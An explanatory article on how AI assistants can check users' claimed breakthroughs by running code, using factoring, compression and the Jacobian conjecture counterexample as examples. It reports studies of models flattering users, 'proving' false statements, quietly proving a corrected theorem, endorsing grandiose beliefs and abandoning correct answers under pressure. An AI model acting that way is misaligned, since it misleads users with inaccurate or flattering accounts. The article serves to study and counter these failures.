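# How AI assistants can test users' technical claims by running code

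## Why technical claims are hard to judge by reading

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People ask these assistants to judge their technical claims, such as a new attack on an encryption system, a faster algorithm, a formula for a physical constant or a proof of an open conjecture. Many assistants can also write programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code cannot affect other systems, so they can test some claims that they could otherwise only read.

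A user might ask whether their fast way to factor large numbers, meaning to recover two primes from their product, is real. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is safe only as long as nobody can do this for numbers of about 2,048 bits. The user's method starts just above the square root of the number and looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. For 8,051 it works on the first try: 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², so 8,051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The arithmetic is correct, but the method, which Pierre de Fermat was using in the 1640s, is quick only when the two primes are close together. For random primes of equal length, every 20 bits added to the number multiplies the steps by about a thousand, and a typical 2,048-bit number would need more than 10^300 steps.

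An assistant that has seen Fermat's method many times in training will probably recognise it. If the user has renamed everything and presented the idea as a theory of "prime resonance", the method is harder to recognise, and the worked example still comes out right. Without a sandbox, the assistant has only the user's text and what it learned in training. A sandbox also lets it run the method on numbers small enough for it to finish and measure how the running time grows, recompute the write-up's figures from their stated inputs, or formalize the argument. Formalizing means writing the argument in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step. Each of these checks usually tests only some of the user's claims.

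Text now carries less information about its author than it used to. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that people take fluent technical language as a sign of expertise because they have few other signs. Working scientists dismiss fringe papers quickly by drawing on years of contact with colleagues, which a language model lacks. A claim written up with a chatbot's help will have clean notation and a tidy abstract whether or not the idea is good.

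### False claims that read well

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models "prove" false statements. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, recent enough that most of the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. GPT-5-mini, given the official solutions, rewrote each problem to ask for a proof of something subtly false. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is incorrect. A medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and removed statements that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504 problems. GPT-5-mini also classified the models' answers, by majority vote over three runs, and agreed with human labels 95% of the time on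 a sample of 250.

The best of the ten models, GPT-5, supplied a proof for 29.0% of the false statements. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so for 70.2%. For the problems that call for a proof, Petrov and colleagues also split the results by whether the model could solve the original, true version:

| Model | All false statements "proved" | Proof problems, original solved | Proof problems, original not solved |
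|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one when a user brings a supposed breakthrough, because we assume the assistant has no solution of its own to compare it with. GPT-5 fails almost half the time in that column.

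Telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it helps a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34.1 points, which put it among the best models on the test. Most of the gain, though, came from answers in which the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. A user who receives such an answer has a valid proof of a different theorem and may well take it as confirmation of the original. Asking models how confident they were helped little. When Petrov and colleagues set up a short conversation in which the false theorem appeared to be the model's own earlier suggestion, the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 points. That set-up is artificial, but it resembles a long chat in which user and assistant have built a theory together.

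All of those models are now superseded. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group in Zurich and Sofia that runs the MathArena evaluations, reports a harder test called BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements made by altering the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. The models had no tools, so they had to judge the statements by reading alone. A model earned credit if it recognised the statement as false or admitted that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. The two successive OpenAI models scored so differently that these results should not be assumed to hold for the later GPT-6 and Claude Fable models. The results do show that a model can be strong at mathematics and still fail to recognise false statements, since GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad but went along with most of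 the false statements in BrokenArXiv.

In a simpler example from physics, Collins and colleagues asked a panel of models to write a journal paper reporting that LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models identified this error. None identified a second error, that LIGO could not have detected a system with so heavy a black hole because the frequency would be too low. Finding the first error only requires comparing two numbers, but most of the models wrote the paper as requested.

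Much of this behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistake or offer praise that the facts don't support. Training is one cause, because developers tune assistants partly on human ratings and raters tend to like agreement. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressed them. The models gave way, flattered or otherwise favoured the user in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate for GPT-6-Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%, but more of its answers then ignored what the user had said about their feelings. These figures may overstate the problem for a factoring method, because the scenarios cover everyday matters without proofs, and models failed least often in science and technology.

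A user's insistence can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A verdict that changes this easily is weak evidence for or against a claim. A measured result, such as the number of steps a program takes to factor a 60-bit number, does not depend on the user's opinion.

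*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real conversations. In this study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, researchers from Anthropic and academia used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool, to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs. They then grouped descriptions of the flagged conversations into clusters. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential. In some clusters, the assistant emphatically endorsed stories of persecution and grandiose identities, even writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, so approval ratings would not have caught the problem and may have contributed to it.

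The rate counts conversations that could mislead someone, but most transcripts do not show whether anyone was misled. The tool analyzed each transcript separately, so a belief that grew over weeks and several chats would show up only in pieces. Some people do act on such beliefs, as Allan Brooks did in 2025 after ChatGPT endorsed his mathematical theory.

### True claims that read badly

An assistant can no longer safely assume that every user who claims a breakthrough is wrong, though a few years ago that would have been a decent rule of thumb. In 2026 AI systems produced three results that would have looked like the work of a crank if a message had announced them before then. They disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. They also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and proved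 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that a claim can be hard to judge by reading even when it is easy to check by computation. The conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Checking a counterexample means computing that determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao called it extremely quick to verify. An assistant can run the check in a sandbox, whereas a reader who relied on the problem's reputation would have rejected the claim.

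These results came from AI companies and professional mathematicians, so they are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with a chatbot. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and gave them to GPT models with a plain prompt and no mathematical hints. They gave unresolved conjectures to a stronger model, with up to three passes in all. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The first pass, which anybody with an account could have run, produced 82 of these 125 at a median cost of about 97 cents per conjecture.

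It is unclear how many of the 125 are correct. A fresh instance of the same model passed 84% of them, but no expert verified any, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading that figure as a rate of solved problems. Several counterexamples seem to exploit careless wording, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single vertex. Some of the proofs were of conjectures already settled in a later preprint. Even so, a stranger with a chatbot's proof of a minor conjecture from last month's preprints may now be right, so the lack of a degree is weaker evidence against such a claim than it used to be.

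Assistants also understate how new a piece of research is. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but in ordinary answers it plainly said so for only 8%. For most of the others, it granted that the question was open and then described related work as having done most of it. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was wider in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.81 across 22 models. When a question had been studied, the six leading systems said so clearly in 88% to 100% of cases. These results concern novelty rather than truth, but a user with a sound new idea may still come away thinking it is old.

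Training a model to be more suspicious does not solve the problem by itself. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model on pairs of true and corrupted statements from research papers. Its score rose from 40.37% to 86.89% on a version of BrokenArXiv that asks the model to disprove false statements. Every statement in that test is false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get full marks. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 200 true and 200 false statements, and it rejected 79% of the false ones but also 51.5% of the true ones. A good score on BrokenMath or BrokenArXiv alone could likewise come from rejecting too much, although GPT-5 also solved 58.2% of the original BrokenMath problems, so it was not refusing everything.

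### Base rates

The reliability of a verdict depends partly on the base rate, the share of claims of that kind that are true. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people claim a breakthrough and ten of them are right. Rejecting every claim would be correct 99% of the time but would miss all ten true claims. At its measured rates, the Euston model would accept about five of the true claims and about 203 of the 990 false ones, so a claim it accepts would have roughly a 1 in 43 chance of being true, up from 1 in 100. Leading models should do better than a small one trained for the purpose in a day. But even a reader that correctly judges 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones would accept nine or ten true claims and about 50 false ones, so about five in six of the claims it accepts would be false.

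If half the claims were true, the same reader's endorsements would be right 95% of the time. The assistant therefore has to consider what kind of claim it has been given, because "a user with a chatbot" is too broad a class to be much use. A claimed fast factoring method follows many failed attempts at a problem that specialists have worked on for decades. A claimed counterexample to a conjecture from a February preprint may be the first serious attempt anyone has made. Base rates also go out of date. One drawn from the letters that mathematics departments received in 2015 would be far too low for the counterexample today, but perhaps still about right for the factoring method.

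## Turning a claim into a test that it could fail

A base rate gives the assistant a starting estimate, and a test can improve that estimate only if the result depends on whether the claim is true. Running Fermat's method on 8,051 again would give the right factors whether or not the method threatens RSA. Counting its steps on random 40-, 50- and 60-bit numbers is a better test, because a method that breaks RSA could not slow down as sharply as Fermat's does.

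The general procedure is:

1. Restate the claim precisely and get the user to agree to the wording.
2. List consequences that must hold if the claim is true.
3. Choose the cheapest one that would probably fail if the claim is false.
4. Write down the inputs, the pass mark and the baseline, which is an existing method or a trivial guess to compare against.
5. Add a positive control, a case known to be right that a sound check must pass, and a negative control, a case known to be wrong or useless that it must fail.
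6. Run the claim and the controls through the same test harness, the code that feeds inputs to a method, runs it and decides whether it passed.
7. Compare the result with the pass mark as written.

If the assistant and the user don't first agree on what a claim means, the assistant may test one that the user never made, much as some models in BrokenMath proved a different theorem. "Faster than quicksort" could mean fewer comparisons, less time on one laptop, or less time on nearly sorted lists. A method could easily be faster on nearly sorted lists but slower in general.

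### Choosing the test

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule by proposing more triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and then to propose triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both the guess and the real rule. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule on their first attempt.

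In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in language models. Prompts to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for models that reason before answering. For models that answer directly, one of the two prompts helped slightly and the other made results worse. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) tested twelve models on a similar game that used categories of things instead of numbers. The best model found the rule in 75% of games, and models that mostly sought confirmation did worse (rank correlation −0.78).

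Confirming tests can still be useful. Bertolazzi and colleagues build on a 1987 analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that a test expected to confirm a guess can refute it if the guess is too broad, but not if it is too narrow. Claimed breakthroughs, such as "compresses any file" or "factors any number", are usually too broad, so the assistant can test cases that the claim covers, as long as it picks ones the user has not tried.

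A method can reproduce every example supplied with it and still fail on new cases, so it needs to be tested on some. In *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model wrote programs for 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. For 106 of the puzzles, at least one program reproduced all the examples. On at least 38 of those 106, the programs chosen as answers still failed on the new grid.

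### Fixing the pass mark and adding controls

An assistant can try many versions of a test in a few minutes, which makes it easy to find one that passes. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes the same point about data analysis. The guarantees of classical statistics assume that researchers choose their hypotheses before seeing the data. An agent that chooses them afterwards loses those guarantees, even if it is cautious about selective reporting.

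The usual remedy is preregistration, recording the plan before the data come in. Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers commit to the model, its settings and the exact prompts, disclose any pilot runs, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. For a user's claim, it is probably enough for the assistant to write a few lines of plan in the conversation before the first run. If the assistant later finds a bug in the harness, it can fix the bug but should say so and rerun everything, including the controls.

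The plan should also list the runs the assistant intends to make. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, give the example of a study with 24 planned runs, of which 20 succeed. A reader who sees only the 20 may find nothing wrong. Waks and Glocker also planted faults in eight study packages and gave the packages to 18 AI reviewers. Nearly all the reviewers noticed faults that left a visible contradiction, such as a claim broader than its evidence. Only one noticed that a required results file was missing, and only two noticed that nobody had declared how the data were split. A simple program with access to the approved plans caught all eight faults. The comparison is uneven because the program also had a rule written for each fault, but it is hard to see how any reviewer could notice that a file was missing without knowing that it should be there.

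Controls show whether the harness can distinguish success from failure. If a positive control fails, the harness may be rejecting methods that work, so a failure of the user's method could be a false refutation, a check that fails although the claim is true. If a negative control passes, a pass for the user's method could be a false confirmation, a check that passes although the claim is false. For a claimed attack on a cipher, the positive control might be a deliberately weakened cipher that a known attack breaks, and the negative control might be random guessing. Controls matter more when the user supplied the harness, because it may be rigged.

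### Claims that are cheaper to check than to find

Some claims come with an answer that settles them and is much easier to check than to find. In 2020 a team spent about 2,700 core-years factoring an 829-bit number, but anyone can check the factors with one multiplication. Guessing a 128-bit key can take up to 2^128 attempts, while testing a proposed key takes one decryption. Leonhard Euler's conjecture on sums of powers stood for almost two centuries until a search found the counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which can be checked on a pocket calculator.

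The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5, is an extreme case. It is the map

F(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

A computer algebra program can work out the nine partial derivatives and confirm that their determinant is −2 everywhere. The last step is to substitute (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) and check that both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the third output coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

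Finding the map was much harder. Tao explained on his blog *What's new* that brute force was unlikely to find it, because the determinant for a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, which must all cancel, while each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician John Baez (2026) reported that several people had already checked the map by computer. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) dated their check in the proof assistant Isabelle to the same day.

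An assistant relying on memory would have got this wrong. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. *One Tiny Map* (Aragon, 2026) describes an assistant that at first rejected the result, then computed the determinant and the points in about thirty seconds and changed its answer. This is a single anecdote from someone promoting a verification tool, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

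This kind of check confirms only what the object itself shows. The map disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open, so the assistant should add the dimensions to the claim "the Jacobian conjecture is false" before marking it as confirmed. Similarly, a user who presents a large number and its factors has shown that they know the factors, but not that they have a method for finding them, because they could have multiplied two primes to get the number. To test a factoring method, the assistant has to choose the number.

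### A worked example: compression below the entropy limit

Suppose a user sends a compressor and a decompressor and writes that the method "beats the entropy limit". Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948 as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible symbol. He proved that no lossless method can average fewer than H bits per symbol on long files from a source that produces symbols independently with those probabilities. If the symbols are bytes and all 256 values are equally likely, H is 8 bits per byte, so no lossless method can make such files smaller on average.

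The assistant should first ask how the user calculated the entropy, because on one reading the claim is true but unremarkable. Many people count how often each character occurs in a file and put those frequencies into the entropy formula. This method ignores the order of the characters, which ordinary compressors exploit. For a file of a million characters that alternates between a and b, the formula gives one bit per character, or 125,000 bytes, but gzip stores the file in about 1,000 bytes.

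Suppose the user means something stronger and agrees to this wording: "The program shrinks every file of 100,000 bytes or more by at least 20%, and the decompressor restores it exactly from the compressed file alone." This is impossible, for a reason that *comp.compression Frequently Asked Questions* (Gailly, 1999) calls the counting argument. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files. If a program shortened every n-bit file, at least two of them would have the same compressed version, and the decompressor could restore at most one.

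Exempting small files does not help. Might points out in *Impossibly good compression* that the same counting argument applies to files just above whatever limit the inventor chooses. Real compressors shorten files that have some structure, as most files people store do, and make other files slightly longer.

We can also use the counting argument to predict the result of a test. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ files of n − k bits or fewer, so less than a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all n-bit files can shrink by k bits or more. For a saving of ten bytes (k = 80), that fraction is below one in 10²³. The user's method is supposed to save 20,000 bytes, so it will almost certainly fail on a randomly chosen file.

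Trying the program on English text would be a weak test, because gzip would also pass. Random data cost almost nothing to make and should defeat any method that does not do the impossible. The assistant could write this plan into the conversation:

- **Inputs:** ten files of 100,000 bytes from the operating system's random number generator, created after the user has handed over both programs.
- **Pass mark:** every compressed file takes 80,000 bytes or fewer, and every restored file matches the original byte for byte.
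- **Baseline:** gzip on the same ten files.

The order matters because a decompressor written after the files exist could contain them. Gailly quotes a wager by Steve Tate with the same safeguard. The inventor sends the decompressor first, Tate replies with a file of at least 100k, and the inventor wins $100 by sending back a compressed version that is 20% shorter. Mike Goldman offered $5,000 and let the inventor send the decompressor last, but counted its size along with the compressed file's. Gailly knew of nobody who had taken up Tate's wager.

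Everything else the decompressor needs counts towards the compressed size, including file names, lengths and the number of times the method ran. Otherwise someone could write a file's contents as one number, use it to name an empty file and claim a compressed size of zero. The harness should therefore give each compressed file a neutral name, copy only that file and the decompressor into a fresh sandbox, and decompress it there.

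One positive control is to run gzip on English text; the harness must confirm that the file shrinks and is restored exactly. A second tests whether the harness accepts successful compression of data that look random. The assistant generates 100,000 bytes from a short seed with a standard pseudorandom generator, then compresses them by storing only the seed. The decompressor contains the generator and recreates the file exactly, so the harness must pass it. This does not contradict the counting argument, because a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different files. For a negative control, the assistant can use a program that cuts off the last fifth of each file. It meets the size target, but the harness must reject it because the restored file doesn't match the original.

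An ordinary compressor will restore the random files intact, but their compressed versions will be slightly larger than the originals. If the program throws information away, the restored files will be wrong. This happened in 1992 with DataFiles/16, a program that WEB Technologies said would reduce any file above 64KB to about a sixteenth of its size. According to the reports that Gailly collected, the magazine *Byte* found that the restored files did not resemble the originals. The company later told a customer that its programmers were working on a rare case in which four numbers in a matrix were equal, and it dropped the product soon afterwards. A user who offers a similar explanation for a failed test can revise the program and try again on new random files, but the report should still include the first result.

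### Which claims a sandbox can test

Compression is easy to test because the claim is about what a program does. Other claims leave less for a sandbox to do:

| Claim | Testability | What a run can show |
|---|---|---|
| "This key decrypts the file" | Directly executable | Whether it is true |
| "This program sorts every list correctly" | Executable in part | One failure refutes it; passes only support it |
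| "This sort never needs more than 5n log₂ n comparisons" | Executable in part | One list that needs more refutes it |
| "The running time eventually grows no faster than n log n" | Not executable | Growth over the sizes tested, which could change later |
| "Call a number resonant if…" | Not executable | Whether any such numbers exist, not whether the definition is useful |
| "Quantum mechanics is really about information" | Not executable | Nothing, unless it predicts different measurements |

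Claims in the middle group can pass many random tests and still be false. In Aragon's account, the assistant sampled values of the Jacobian map and reported that the map appeared to reach every point in the target space. Exact algebra later showed that the map misses a curve of points. A curve takes up no volume in three-dimensional space, so random sampling would almost never hit it.

Sometimes an assistant can refute a claim just by reading it. The counting argument already refutes the compression claim, and running the program mainly lets the user see where it fails. A sort that always puts five items in order with six yes-or-no comparisons is impossible for a similar reason, since five items have 120 possible orders and six comparisons can distinguish only 64. Before rejecting a claim this way, the assistant should check that the theorem applies. The limit on comparisons doesn't apply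 to counting sort, a standard method that sorts whole numbers without comparing them. The assistant should also check that the supposed theorem has been proved. Before July 2026, contradicting the Jacobian conjecture made a claim suspect but didn't refute it. Official approval doesn't prove a claim either. Gailly notes that in 1996 the US patent office granted a patent on a method said to shorten any input by at least one bit.

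Some claims are too vague to be true or false as they stand, such as "prime numbers resonate with recursive coherence". The assistant can ask the user for one number the theory predicts, or one observation that would change their mind. If that doesn't work, it can suggest two or three precise versions and let the user choose. If the user accepts none of them, the assistant should say that the claim is not testable as stated. If it instead picks a convenient version without asking and refutes that, it hasn't tested what the user meant.

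### Advice written for users

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in September, gives similar advice to people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. It recommends starting with a model that has no memory of the project. The user decides how much weight to give the model's answer, then gives it the write-up with a neutral prompt that does not say whose work it is. Next, the user states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, preregisters its predictions and runs an experiment that would show whether the hypothesis is false. If the full experiment is too expensive, eggsyntax suggests shrinking the hypothesis until it can be tested.

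Asking a fresh model is quick, but the model still judges the claim only by reading it. One commenter tried the prompt on a crank-style essay they had written, which argued that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. Another commenter remembered hearing a similar idea at conferences on ageing, so some of the praise may have been fair. Even so, eggsyntax found Gemini too ready to flatter, even with the neutral prompt, and planned to stop recommending it.

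Charlie Steiner raised a more basic objection, that much good science involves no new hypothesis or experiment. Scientists also make exploratory observations, explain existing results and find simpler theories that make the same predictions. Steiner worried that readers would feel the standards were there to win an argument against them. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them. An assistant talking to one user can avoid this problem by saying that a sandbox cannot test the claim, without concluding that the claim is unscientific.

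Commenters also disagreed about whether to decide in advance how much the model's answer should count. One preferred to engage with the model's criticisms on their merits. eggsyntax replied that people in this position have already had plenty of feedback on details, and that they find it easy to dismiss an unwelcome answer if they haven't committed beforehand. Both points seem right, but the case for committing in advance is stronger when the answer is a measurement, such as a byte count, that contains no argument to engage with.

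eggsyntax partly exempts pure mathematics from the experimental stage. That is reasonable for a long abstract proof but too generous for a counterexample or a formula, which a computer can often check faster than any experiment in physics.

Another commenter wondered how anyone could believe in a false breakthrough in computer science when they could just run the algorithm. The commenter then remembered once thinking they had solved P versus NP. They had found a way to turn hard logic puzzles into easy ones, but turning the answers back into solutions to the original puzzles was as hard as ever. A test that stopped at the easy puzzles would have missed the mistake, so the test had to start with an original puzzle and check the final answer against it.

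## Running a claimed attack or algorithm on small instances

Most users who claim to break RSA cannot show it at 2,048 bits, a size used in practice. The assistant can instead run the method on small instances, such as numbers of 40, 60, 80 and 100 bits. Success at 40 bits is almost no evidence by itself because every factoring method works at that size. The assistant learns more by measuring how steeply the running time rises, how often the method succeeds at each size, and how both compare with methods that have been in textbooks for decades.

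### Setting up the runs

For a factoring claim, the harness picks two random primes of equal length, multiplies them and passes only the product N to the method. It then checks that the method's answer divides N and is neither 1 nor N. It repeats this with perhaps 20 fresh numbers at each size. For an attack on a cipher, the harness keeps the key secret, gives the method some messages with their encrypted versions, and tests the returned key on a message the method has not seen.

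The method must not have access to the secret primes. If it runs in the same program as the harness, it could read them from memory. If the harness draws them from a fixed seed, the method could regenerate them. A leak can happen without any intent to cheat, for example when code that a chatbot wrote over a long project loads a forgotten file of saved factors. It is safer to generate the numbers in one process and run the method in a separate sandbox that receives only N. Numbers chosen by the user can't replace generated ones, because they may happen to suit the method.

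Random instances are right for RSA because real keys use random primes, but for other problems they can be too easy. Suppose a user claims a fast method for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Random instances with few conditions per variable have so many solutions that simple methods find one quickly. The hardest random instances have about 4.27 conditions per variable, so the harness should include some near that ratio. Even then, passing the test doesn't show that the method solves every instance quickly, because some instances are unlikely to be generated at random.

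The harness also needs baselines. For factoring, *FactHacks* (Bernstein, Heninger and Lange, 2012) lists the standard methods and provides code snippets for SageMath, a free mathematics system. Some of these methods, such as Fermat's, work only on weak keys, and a user may have rediscovered one without knowing it.

### What the growth shows

Trial division, the simplest baseline, divides N by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one of them divides it evenly. A 40-bit N made from two 20-bit primes has a factor below 2²⁰, or about a million, so there are at most about half a million odd numbers to try. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

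John Pollard's rho method, from 1975, is much faster. It builds a sequence by repeatedly squaring the last number, adding a constant and keeping the remainder after division by N. Dividing the terms by a prime factor p of N can leave only p different remainders, so two terms will probably share a remainder after roughly √p steps, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. Their difference is then a multiple of p, and its greatest common divisor with N usually reveals p.

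Adding 20 bits to N adds ten bits to each prime. That multiplies the work of trial division by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the work of Pollard's rho by 2⁵ = 32. If a method's running time grows with the cube of the number of bits, going from 40 to 60 bits multiplies it by only (60/40)³, or about 3.4. The table gives the work at each size as a multiple of the work at 40 bits:

| Size of N | Trial division | Pollard's rho | Cubic-time method |
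|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 bits | 1,024 | 32 | 3.4 |
| 80 bits | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 8 |
| 100 bits | 1.07 billion | 32,768 | 15.6 |
| 120 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 27 |

Factoring a 100-bit number by trial division can take more than six days at a billion divisions a second. Pollard's rho needs about 34 million steps, which take a few minutes even in a slow programming language. A user's method that is really trial division in new notation will therefore become impractical at sizes that rho handles easily. A method that only matches rho is no threat to RSA, because better methods exist for larger numbers, and standard software factors a 200-bit number in seconds. *Integer Factorization via Tensor Network Schnorr’s Sieving* (2024) notes that the best classical method known is the general number field sieve. The sieve's running time grows more slowly than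 any fixed root of the number being factored but faster than any fixed power of its number of bits.

Growth over a short range can mislead. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/20) steps for an n-bit number doubles its work with every 20 bits. From 40 to 120 bits, its work grows by a factor of 16, less than the cubic method's 27. But at 2,048 bits it needs about 10³⁰ times as much work as at 40, while the cubic method needs about 134,000 times as much. Over the short range, the two methods differ in how much the work grows with each additional 20 bits. The exponential method's ratio stays at 2, while the cubic method's falls from 3.4 to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7. Noise in the timings can easily hide a difference that small, and so can the fixed time a program takes to start. Counting steps avoids both problems, and testing larger numbers widens the gap.

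If the method really is cubic, the assistant can test it at full size instead of extrapolating. A method that takes a millisecond at 40 bits should then take a little over two minutes at 2,048 bits, so the assistant can generate a fresh 2,048-bit number and run the method on it. If the user objects that this would take far too long, its running time grows faster than they claimed.

The harness should count a run that hits the time limit as a failure rather than leave it out. Pollard's p − 1 method finds a prime factor p quickly if p − 1 has only small prime factors. With a limit of 1,000 on the prime factors of p − 1, by a rough estimate, the method succeeds on two-thirds of random 40-bit numbers, one in six at 60 bits and one in 50 at 80 bits. Its successes take about the same number of steps at every size, so a graph of the successful runs alone would be nearly flat and look like a breakthrough.

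### An attack that ran at full size

The 2022 break of SIKE shows how quickly running code can settle a claim when the code works at real sizes. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers, and had recently reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. It relied on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a kind of map, between two given elliptic curves. SIDH, the key exchange at its core, also publishes where the secret map sends certain extra points. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) used those points to recover the secret.

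Castryck and Decru published their code with the paper. The code solved $IKEp217, a reduced instance for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in about six minutes on a single processor core. They had no way of knowing its secret beforehand. The preprint, as quoted in Doge Protocol's *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) on NIST's forum, also mentions runs on random instances, which use fresh keys.

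The times at larger sizes were just as important. Onuki (2022) reports in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* that the attack took 62 minutes on SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed for real use, and 20 hours 37 minutes on SIKEp751, the largest. The number in each name is the size in bits of the prime p that the version uses. Going from 434 to 751 bits multiplied the time by about 20, which roughly fits a running time that grows as between the fifth and sixth power of the number of bits. The best general attack known before then needed at least about p^(1/4) steps, so the same increase would have multiplied its work by about 2⁷⁹.

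Other people could check all this within days of the preprint's appearance on 30 July. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, the slides for a talk on 1 August, Sutherland (2022) announced a demonstration of the code solving the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes. By 8 August, Pope (2022) had described a second implementation in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. Oudompheng and Pope (2022) later explained in *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath* how they had replaced some of the original computations with explicit formulas. A second implementation is useful because it is unlikely to repeat a mistake or a trick in the first.

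Castryck and Decru's final version breaks SIKEp434 in about ten minutes instead of an hour. Running times depend heavily on the code and the machine, so getting a different time from the user's does not by itself refute the user's claim. Onuki's slides mark the isogeny problem without the extra points as unbroken, so concluding from the attack that "isogeny cryptography is broken" would have been too broad.

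The assistant can test an attack like this on keys it has just generated, but running one against a real system would need permission.

### A method that worked only on small numbers

In March 2021 Claus-Peter Schnorr, a well-known cryptographer, posted a factoring paper whose abstract ended "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem." The claim was worth testing because of Schnorr's reputation and because his method was precise enough to program.

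Like many factoring methods, the method looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, as 90² and 7² do for 8,051. For large N, such pairs are too rare to find directly, so it builds one from many relations. A relation is a pair of whole numbers u and v such that u, v and the difference between u and vN all have only small prime factors. With enough relations, linear algebra finds a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times, which gives the two squares.

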